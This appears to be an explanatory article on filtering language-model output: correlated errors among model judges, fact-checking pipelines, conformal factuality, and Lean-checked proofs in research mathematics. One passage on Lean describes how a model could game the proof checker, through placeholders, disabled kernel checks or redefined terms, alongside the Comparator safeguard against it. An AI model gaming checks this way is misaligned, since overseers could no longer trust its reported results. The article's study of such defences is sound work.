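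A stricter filter saves more of the expert's time but loses more true claims. Suppose a higher threshold lowers f from 10 to 1 percent and t from 95 to 50 percent. The expert now needs only 1.4 reviews per true claim, but the filter rejects half of the true claims. That loss is acceptable if the generator can easily produce more of them, but not if the only valid proof of an open conjecture may be among the rejected candidates. Nie and colleagues have such problems in mind, so they first set the largest acceptable share of valid solutions to lose, for instance 5 percent, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

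This reasoning depends on an expert checking the accepted claims. If the claims go straight to readers, or an accepted program goes straight into use, false positives cause the harm, so the operator should limit them first.

How strict a filter should be also depends on how many attempts are available. Iyengar examined a language model that judged proposed repairs to real software. When there was only one proposal per issue, rejecting those that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the model rejected correct repairs and there were no others to use instead. His planning method therefore used no filter for a single attempt, a lenient one for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more. However, he counted an issue left without a repair as a failure, so a user who would rather have no repair than a faulty one might still want the filter.

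Stroebl and colleagues consider false negatives less serious than false positives, since a system can keep sampling until a correct answer passes. But more samples will not help if the generator always writes its correct answers in a form that the filter rejects. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that check mathematical answers against an answer key, using different ways of writing the same answer. In one class of 15,704 variants, one checker rejected 50 percent and another 4.4 percent.

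*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses systems that can accept a candidate, reject it, or send it to a slower and more reliable check. The operator sets two score thresholds based on how harmful each kind of error is and how many resources the slower check uses. Only the uncertain candidates, which score between the thresholds, go to the slower check. This requires scores that distinguish claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely. A filter that gives every claim a 5 percent chance of being true is perfectly calibrated if 5 percent of claims are true, but it is useless for choosing which ones to check.

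### When models make the same mistakes

The rise from 33 to 83 percent precision required two filters with independent errors. Two language models often learn from much the same text, so they may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

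More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing those of similar ability from different developers. One plausible reason is that strong models no longer make the careless mistakes that differ from model to model, so their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

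Similar results come from tasks without multiple-choice options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting on 568 questions. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between small models' errors in estimating quantities, after reducing the influence of extreme cases. Mistakes in an answer key can create this pattern, because models that give the true answer all appear to make the same error. In this study, however, removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5 percent, so the answer key was not the main cause.

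These correlations greatly reduce the value of asking several judges. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the average of n votes is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise this above 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same argument for language-model judges with positively correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. The panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

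Voting can even lower precision. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them passed at least six of eight judges. If the judges had made independent errors at the same average rate, about 15 percent would have. A wrong answer that passes most judges will pass a majority vote almost every time. Going from one randomly chosen judge to a majority of nine such calls raised f from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and t from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so the ratio t/f fell slightly. On GPQA, wrong answers passed fewer judges, so the same change reduced f by a quarter and raised t. With 64 candidates per question, it improved final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

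Asking the same judge again has the same limit. Nie and colleagues sampled up to 64 verdicts on each solution from one model, and the rejection rate for invalid solutions soon levelled off. More votes give a better estimate of how likely the model is to reject a solution, but they do not make it notice an error that it usually overlooks.

### Models that favour their own answers

Errors that models share do the most harm when those models are the generator and its filter. In one test, Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong. In several cases, the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

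*Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Such a filter has both a high t and a high f, so it approves most claims, whether true or false.

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Filtering helped least when a model judged its own answers, somewhat more when it judged answers from related models, and most when it judged answers from another family. Training in reasoning made two families of Qwen models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

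This may be partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem, so they gain less from checking it again. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of its solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for older models. Lu and colleagues also found that a judge accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own, which they interpret as a bias towards familiar reasoning. Another possible explanation is that strong models write similar solutions, since Zhou and colleagues' results show that strong models' errors are harder to catch anyway.

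### What reduces shared errors

Lu and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy, which is to use a different model as the filter. The benefit varies, partly because models with different names are not always different models. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. Lu and colleagues counted the original and further-trained versions of the same model as different families, so their result does not show that the filter must come from a different company.

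Evidence is mixed on which differences between models reduce shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, models from the same company agreed in their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, being from the same company added only 2 points, and the models' accuracy mattered more. The study of small models' estimates found no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. To find out whether a second model helps, an operator has to test both models on examples with known answers.

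A panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote can still be a reasonable choice without an answer key, because a user might not know which model to trust.

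Checking a claim against different evidence is more promising than asking for another opinion from a model with similar training. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows why in a simple mathematical model. Suppose a fifth of a generator's claims are false, and no available critic can detect a tenth of those errors. Then at least 2 percent of the generated claims will be false and undetected, however many critics there are. A calculation, a program run or a document can expose such an error if it does not depend on what the models learned. *T1* (2025), for example, combines a small model's verdict with a check by a software tool. Documents are not fully independent of the models' training, because a popular falsehood may appear in both the search results and the training text.

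A *sound checker* has an f of zero for the exact statement it checks, so its precision is 100 percent at any base rate, however persuasive the generator's errors are. Extra attempts can only help. When true claims are rare, finding one takes more computing time but adds no false positives.

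## How are false statements removed from factual prose?

No sound checker exists for biographies, news or encyclopaedia articles. A program can confirm every step of a formal proof, but to confirm a date of birth it has to find a record and interpret it. Filters for prose therefore work in several steps, and each step can add errors.

This short biography of an invented violinist serves as an example: "Marta Quell is a much-loved Chilean violinist. Born in Valdivia in 1951, she studied in Vienna and won the city's Kessler Prize in 1974. The award made her reputation in Europe."

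The filter begins with claim decomposition, which splits the text into separate claims about Quell's profession and nationality, her birthplace, her year of birth, her studies, the prize, and the effect of the prize on her reputation. Later steps handle each claim on its own, so the filter must replace "she" and "the award" with names. It then selects the claims that evidence could settle, so it leaves out "much-loved".

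Next, the filter searches for evidence. Suppose an orchestra's website confirms her profession, nationality, birthplace and year of birth, and a newspaper archive reports that she won the prize in 1976. The search finds nothing about Vienna or her reputation. The filter then labels three claims as supported, one as contradicted and two as undecided.

The last step is to edit the text. If the filter deletes every unsupported claim, the reader learns only that Quell is a Chilean violinist born in Valdivia in 1951. If it deletes only the contradicted claim, the final sentence refers to an award that the text no longer mentions. The filter could also correct 1974 to 1976, which keeps the most interesting fact in the biography.

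How a filter treats undecided claims matters because they are common. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims from language models' answers with Google search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 3 percent and left 42 percent undecided. A filter that kept only supported claims would have deleted 144 claims, only nine of which the search results contradicted.

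### Errors in splitting and selecting claims

Min and colleagues' method for splitting biographies into claims does not replace pronouns. For example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This claim is useless as a search query because it doesn't include his name. SAFE, a 2024 successor by Wei and colleagues, added steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims.

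Song, Kim and Iyyer found that SAFE still extracted statements nobody could check. For example, it extracted the claim that the pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape from an explanation of why beetroot is red. It also split text too finely, turning a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims that began with "Longwood House is a place" and ended with its rank among the world's Napoleonic museums. Trivial claims like the first are almost always true, so they raise the measured share of true claims without making the text more reliable.

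VeriScore reads the neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns and other references mean, and extracts only events and states that an outside source could confirm. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of 360 judgements. It extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and almost none from short stories, which contain few claims that can be checked.

VeriScore's caution also makes it miss checkable information. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested several methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They divided each sentence into separate pieces of information and measured how many of the checkable pieces appeared in the extracted claims. Nearly everything VeriScore extracted was checkable, but it captured only 56 percent of the checkable information. Their own method,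 Claimify, captured 88 percent and was almost as good at leaving out uncheckable information.

An error in the skipped material never reaches the filter. It stays in the final text if the system only deletes rejected claims from the original. If the system instead builds the final text from approved claims, the error is dropped, along with any true information that was skipped.

Missing context can also change the filter's verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits the subject of electric vehicles. A search might find him opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare, and the filter would then reject an accurate report of what he said on the podcast.

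To measure how often this happens, they used a language model to write a full version of each claim, with as much context as possible. They then searched for evidence on both the short and full versions and compared the verdicts. With Claimify and Google, the short version passed and the full one failed in 6.5 percent of cases, and the reverse happened in 5 percent. In another 8 percent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, evidence about a building architect named Miller might seem to confirm that "Miller has been described as an architect", even though the original sentence called a different Miller the architect of an immigration policy. The other methods did slightly worse.

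Some sentences are ambiguous. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify uses the surrounding text to choose a reading and drops the sentence if readers would probably disagree about what it means. Depending on the language model, it dropped between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences for this reason.

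Other claims lose their meaning when divided. Song, Kim and Iyyer examined an answer stating that a 1968 championship victory had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A filter could confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory contributed to the reputation. The sentence about Quell's award has the same structure, as do many explanations and historical judgements, so this approach suits biographies better than essays.

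### Filters that question the model itself

Once a filter has a list of claims, it can check them against other answers from the same model. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Manakul and colleagues, samples several answers to the same prompt and checks whether the others support each sentence of the first. It assumes that a model will repeat what it has learned but vary the details when it is guessing.

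Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, turns this variation into a number. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It is in Paris" count as one answer. In its simplest form, if a share pᵢ of the answers belongs to group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is zero when all the answers agree. It is 0.33 if nine of ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. A filter rejects answers whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

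Another approach is to check a claim by asking about related facts. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had an examiner model cross-examine the model that made the claim. The examiner can be a different model or the same one with different instructions. It asks a series of questions, can follow up on the answers, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. Under questioning, it named Hymenaeus as the god and Hera as the goddess, so the examiner rejected the claim.

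On the Natural Questions dataset, 53 percent of ChatGPT's claims were correct. When ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and took a majority vote, it caught 76 percent of the false ones, and 82 percent of the claims it rejected were false. These figures imply that about 80 percent of the accepted claims were true. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 29 percent of the false claims, which implies that about 61 percent of the accepted claims were true.

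This gain is much larger than that of the Qwen-2 models, whose accuracy on questions from the same dataset changed by less than one point when they judged their own answers. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but asking a model related questions may reveal uncertainty that asking it to judge its answer directly does not.

Cohen and colleagues also had the models write false claims on purpose. ChatGPT rejected 87 to 99 percent of these, depending on the dataset, but only 76 to 84 percent of its genuine errors. Tests that use deliberately false claims can therefore make a filter look better than it is in practice.

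A filter's results also depend on how the checking questions are asked. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a model writes a draft, plans questions that would test it, answers them, and then revises the draft. ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

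The researchers tried two methods: letting the model see its draft while answering the questions, and having it answer each question separately without the draft, so that it could not copy its earlier mistake. On biographies by the model Llama 65B, the share of supported facts was 55.9 percent in the drafts, 60.8 percent with the first method and 63.7 percent with the second. The share reached 71.4 percent when the model also compared each separate answer with the draft before revising. In a test with lists, open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, possibly because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

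The average number of facts in each biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By a rough estimate, multiplying these averages by the shares above, unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. SelfCheckGPT removed many more supported facts when Dhuliawala and colleagues applied it to biographies by GPT-3. At the threshold they chose, it reduced supported facts from about 7.1 to 3.6 and unsupported ones from 8.5 to 2.4. Their own procedure left 6.2 supported facts and 2.8 unsupported ones.

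All these filters miss errors that a model makes consistently. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. It has six. When questioned, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both answers are true of a cube, so they were consistent with each other and the examiner had no contradiction to find. Among the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read closely, the model had answered at least one question wrongly in about 80 percent of the cases where a false claim passed.

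A popular misconception would also pass, with a semantic entropy near zero, and a different examiner that shares the misconception would not catch it. For rare facts, the model may have no reliable knowledge to draw on. Dhuliawala and colleagues' system produced more accurate biographies than PerplexityAI for frequent subjects, but PerplexityAI, which could search, was more accurate for the rarest.

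### Filters that search for evidence

Filters that consult sources differ mainly in how they search. FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia. SAFE writes a series of Google queries, using earlier results to improve the next query. VeriScore searches for the claim itself and reads up to ten short extracts from the results page.

People who look at the same evidence do not always reach the same verdict. Song, Kim and Iyyer gave three annotators the same 50 claims and search results, and all three agreed on 82 percent of the claims. The best automatic judge they trained had an F1 score of 0.84 against the human labels. F1 combines precision and the share of relevant cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

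Short extracts work well when a source states the claim in similar words, but less well when the filter has to connect several facts. One of the undecided claims was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period, and the researchers found nothing for or against the claim even after searching extensively themselves.

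If an answer cites sources, a filter can test whether those sources are enough to produce it. *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller model the question and only the documents that a larger model cited. The smaller model has memorized less from training, so it depends more on the documents. If its answer matches the larger model's, the system accepts it. Otherwise the system keeps the statements on which the two agree, discards the rest, and has the larger model try again with more documents. This improved results by an average of 1.5 to 7 percentage points on three sets of questions. However, the filter tests whether an answer is faithful to its sources, so a false document can lead both models to a wrong answer.

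Searching can also make a filter worse. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM to write news stories based on false or inaccurate premises, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They split the stories into claims by hand and checked each one. GPT-4o's stories contained 697 claims, 165 of which were true. GPT-4o then judged these claims, first from memory and then with Google results.

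| Claims | Judged true | Judged false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 true claims, from memory | 143 | 4 | 18 |
| 165 true claims, with search | 112 | 24 | 29 |
| 532 false claims, from memory | 29 | 206 | 297 |
| 532 false claims, with search | 68 | 381 | 83 |

The table includes a few correct verdicts for which GPT-4o gave faulty reasons. Without these, it correctly judged 87 percent of the true claims and 38 percent of the false ones from memory. It rarely judged a false claim to be true, but it was undecided about more than half of the false claims. Yao and colleagues suggest that true claims are easier because they are more likely to appear in the training text. Claims from national news were also much easier to judge than those from local news, presumably for the same reason.

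Searching reduced undecided claims from 45 to 16 percent of the total, but raised wrong verdicts from 4.7 to 13 percent. Of the 92 wrong verdicts, 55 came from irrelevant search results, 27 from faulty reasoning, and 10 from searches that found nothing. GPT-4o often gave a verdict even without results, and may have treated the empty list as evidence that the claim was false.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the filter does with undecided claims. If a cautious publisher keeps only claims judged true, the table shows that checking claims with search instead of from memory lowers precision from 83 to 62 percent and loses more of the true claims. If a more permissive publisher deletes only claims judged false, search raises precision from 33 to 48 percent.

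The stories were an unusually hard test because there is usually no record that contradicts an invented event, and GPT-4o received only a few short extracts from one search per claim. A current model that could search repeatedly and read whole pages would probably do better. Its operator would still need to measure wrong and undecided verdicts separately, since a fall in undecided verdicts can hide a rise in wrong ones.

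### Conformal factuality

The filters described so far give no guarantee about how often their final texts contain a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* addresses this by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a margin for new ones without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

The operator first collects n answers, splits them into claims, and has people label each claim true or false. A scoring method then assigns each claim a confidence level. Mohri and Hashimoto's most successful method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.

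For each labelled answer, the operator finds the lowest threshold at which every retained claim is true. If an answer has true claims scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and false claims scored 0.6 and 0.2, the threshold must be just above 0.6 to remove both false claims. This also removes the true claim at 0.5. If an answer has no false claims, its threshold can be low enough to keep everything.

The operator now has n thresholds and chooses a target error rate α. After sorting the thresholds from smallest to largest, the operator uses the one in position

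⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 labelled answers and a target error rate of 10 percent, this is the 90th smallest. The system applies it to every new answer and deletes all claims that score below it.

The method guarantees that

probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim ≥ 1 − α.

A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new answer is like the 99 labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, in which case the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim.

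This guarantee applies to whole answers, so it is stricter than 90 percent precision. An answer with nineteen true claims and one false claim fails. This is why only about a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies passed, even though many of the others contained much true information.

The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even one that assigns scores at random, but better scores let the system keep more of the text. Poor scores place false claims near the top, so the threshold has to be high and the system deletes nearly everything.

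Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25 to 80 percent. For Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, where the claims were steps in a solution, removing only about 10 percent produced a similar gain.

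The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the labelled answers and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. It fails if the operator labels answers about famous people and users then ask about obscure ones. It can also fail if the generator changes. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from other models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods seemed to withstand the change, but they removed much more text and worked better with some models than with others.

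Smaller changes can also make calibration unreliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the task the same but varied eight small models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the numerical precision with which the computer stores the model. Tests that kept the same settings after calibration substantially overstated how reliable the models would be once those settings changed. An operator who switches to a cheaper version of the same model should therefore calibrate again. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version of conformal prediction for changes in subject matter.

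Even without any such change, the guarantee holds only on average across questions. If four fifths of the questions concern famous people and 95 percent of the filtered answers to these are error-free, the system can meet a 90 percent target with only 70 percent of the other answers error-free. A user who asks only about obscure people would then get answers with errors 30 percent of the time, three times the rate the target allows.

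The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which used 25 answers to set the threshold and 25 to test it, the result had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits. More labelled answers reduce this variation. They also allow stricter targets, since the lowest error rate that n answers can guarantee is 1/(n + 1).

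The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves using Google, counting subjective statements as acceptable and unverifiable ones as unacceptable. If the labels repeat an error that is common on the web, the filtered answers can contain that error more often than the target allows.

### What the reader loses

The proof behind conformal factuality requires a threshold that leaves no false claims in any answer, however bad. A threshold that deletes everything always meets this requirement, because an empty answer contains no false claims. The guarantee therefore does not cover how useful the remaining text will be.

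The filter's cuts to GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy were acceptable. It removed statements about his date of birth, birthplace and award nominations, but kept those about his career at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. The result for John Estes was less satisfactory. GPT-4's original answer listed four people of that name and included a note that more information was needed to identify which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so the reader could no longer tell that the question was ambiguous.

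To take such losses into account, VeriScore uses a measure from SAFE that rewards both accuracy and the amount of true information. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, C the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full marks on quantity. Then

P = S/C, R = min(S/K, 1), and score = 2PR/(P + R).

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Song, Kim and Iyyer set K to the median number of claims in the models' answers, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 26 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.69. If a filter removes all eight unsupported claims but also six supported ones, P rises to 1 but the score falls to 0.63. If it removes all eight unsupported claims and only two supported ones, the score rises to 0.76.

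The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary, as Song, Kim and Iyyer acknowledge. No single value suits both a reader who wants a full biography and one who only needs a date. A short answer to a simple question is penalised when other models have added unnecessary detail. A newer version of GPT-3.5 scored well below an older one on average because its answers were about half as long, though some users might have preferred the shorter answers.

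A filter can also keep a claim but make it less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows this, although their experiments only deleted claims. If a system has low confidence in which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, it can still give his birthplace as Kentucky. In Quell's biography, "won the Kessler Prize in the 1970s" would have been true whether the year was 1974 or 1976.

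## How well does filtering work in research mathematics?

Mathematics suits generate-and-filter systems better than any other subject because it has sound checkers, which factual prose lacks, and because checking a proof does not require finding records of past events. Anyone who accepts the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems a proof relies on can check each step by reading it.

Researchers use two kinds of filter. One is a language model that reads a proof in ordinary mathematical English and looks for mistakes. It can read anything a mathematician might write, but it passes some wrong proofs and rejects some right ones. The other is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Lean accepts only valid proofs, but very little research mathematics has been written in it.

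### What Lean guarantees

A small program called the kernel determines whether a Lean proof is valid. Most Lean proofs use tactics, commands that search for a chain of inferences. A faulty tactic does little harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), the kernel's acceptance establishes that one exact formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. It does not establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, that the result is new, or that it matters.

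Even the narrow guarantee can fail when a model exploits loopholes to get a proof accepted. A submission could contain a placeholder that makes Lean accept the claim without proof, or an instruction that switches off the kernel's checks. It could also redefine a term in the theorem so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match a separate copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in an isolated environment. Users then need to trust only the kernel, Comparator, the isolation software and the people who wrote the formal statement.

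A problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, number 741 on a website that Bloom runs, shows why the statement matters. Part of it concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that the set contains. For some sets this share keeps fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish upper density, lower density and, where the share settles, exact density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an earlier proof-search system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density is still open. Lean can certify both the proof and the disproof because they concern different statements, but it cannot determine which statement Erdős meant.

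### Open problems that no simple program can check

When the solution to a problem is a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, an ordinary program can often test it without Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom examined two sets of open problems that rely on such programs and found several weaknesses. Some problems in the first set, HorizonMath, require an exact formula for a number known only numerically. The program compares the formula's value with the known digits. A match is good evidence that the formula is correct, but not a proof. A language model also has to check whether the "formula" is just the digits copied out.

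The second set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a program written for each problem to check proposed solutions. In July 2026 its organisers removed two problems because the programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The organisers also estimate that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems are unsolvable. A program that tests objects can never confirm that the required object does not exist.

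Formal proofs avoid these difficulties, because a model can prove either a conjecture or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 conjectures that Bloom selected for interest and difficulty from the 652 problems then open on his site. Lean statements already existed for 50. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation. Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

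The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000. One of these, dating from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, as with the powers of two. The conjecture was that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra disproved it.

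GPT-6 Astra's success varied greatly between conjectures. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of coverage predicts this pattern when the chance of success differs greatly between problems. Extra attempts helped with the few conjectures that the model could solve some of the time.

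Filtering with Lean produces false negatives when a model finds a correct argument but fails to write it in Lean. The argument may depend on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The model would then have to prove those results too, which can take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. Their benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a solution to a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would often regard that as a final answer.

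### Correct answers to the wrong problem

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia uses the other kind of filter, a language model that reads proofs written in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's site. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their specialties, quickly narrowed these down, and specialists examined the most promising ones. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended.

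| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as Erdős meant it | 13 |

Of the answers that passed the filter, 31.5 percent were technically correct and 6.5 percent correctly answered the intended problem. The team therefore had to grade about 15 answers for each useful one. Filtering still saved them a lot of work, because they could not have examined answers to all 700 problems.

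The verifier's error rates are harder to determine because nobody graded the answers it rejected. It passed at least 22 percent of the wrong answers. That figure (137 of 625) assumes that Aletheia answered every problem and that the verifier rejected no correct answers; otherwise, the share would be higher.

The other 50 technically correct answers proved something other than what Erdős meant to ask. The difference between the statement a filter checks and the statement someone meant is the *specification gap*. Most of these cases arose because Aletheia had not received the definitions that Bloom's site uses. For example, "convolution" can mean combining two functions using pairs of numbers with a given sum, or using pairs with a given product. Both meanings are standard, but only one gives the intended problem. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which often made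 the problem trivial.

Copying a problem accurately does not guarantee that it is stated as its author intended. Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution to problem 75 as the site stated it. The site had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

A perfect test of correctness would have removed the 137 flawed answers and kept the other 63, but only 13 of those (21 percent) answered the intended question. The other 50 were based on misreadings of the question, which Lean would not have caught if its formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

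Eight of the 13 useful answers were not new. Five pointed to solutions that already existed in the literature, and in three more cases Aletheia produced a solution but people later found an earlier one. That left five apparently new results, three of which solved only part of a problem. The count of new results had once been nine, but it fell as Feng and colleagues searched the literature and consulted outside experts. They found this search harder than checking the proofs. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered another.

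They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without crediting it. They judge that none of the five new results would merit a research paper on its own, although mathematicians working with AI later extended one into a paper.

A Lean certificate also doesn't show whether a proof properly credits earlier work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten had Lean certificates. Scientific American reported that experts thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

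### Translating mathematics into Lean

If a language model also writes the formal statement, it can introduce a specification gap of its own. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 143 problems in theoretical computer science, using a system in which one agent translates statements and others prove them. The system produced statements that Lean could process for nearly every problem, but only about 57 to 62 percent of its attempts preserved the original meaning, depending on the underlying model. The same models did worse when used directly, as did general-purpose coding agents.

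The share of faithful statements could be even lower among those a system proves. A missing condition can make a hard problem easy, so a prover may succeed more often on a mistranslation than on the real problem. Aletheia's results fit this pattern, since 50 of its 63 correct answers addressed the wrong problem. Some mistranslations instead make a true claim false, which a prover may reveal by proving the negation.

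Chen and colleagues describe several ways to test a translation. If a trusted formal version exists, a program can try to prove that it and the translation imply each other, although a failure may only mean that the program did not search long enough. Another method checks that the translation implies, and is implied by, a set of simpler statements that together capture the original claim. Both methods require someone to have already formalised the claim correctly in some form. If nobody has, two language models can compare the translation with the source text. The whole system is then no longer sound for the original claim, because a filter that makes mistakes selects the statement that the proof checker checks.

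A dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Liu reports that OpenAI released the proof in September 2026 with about 230,000 lines of Lean. It concerned the equations with an added force, not the version with a million-dollar prize. Critics questioned who deserved credit and whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

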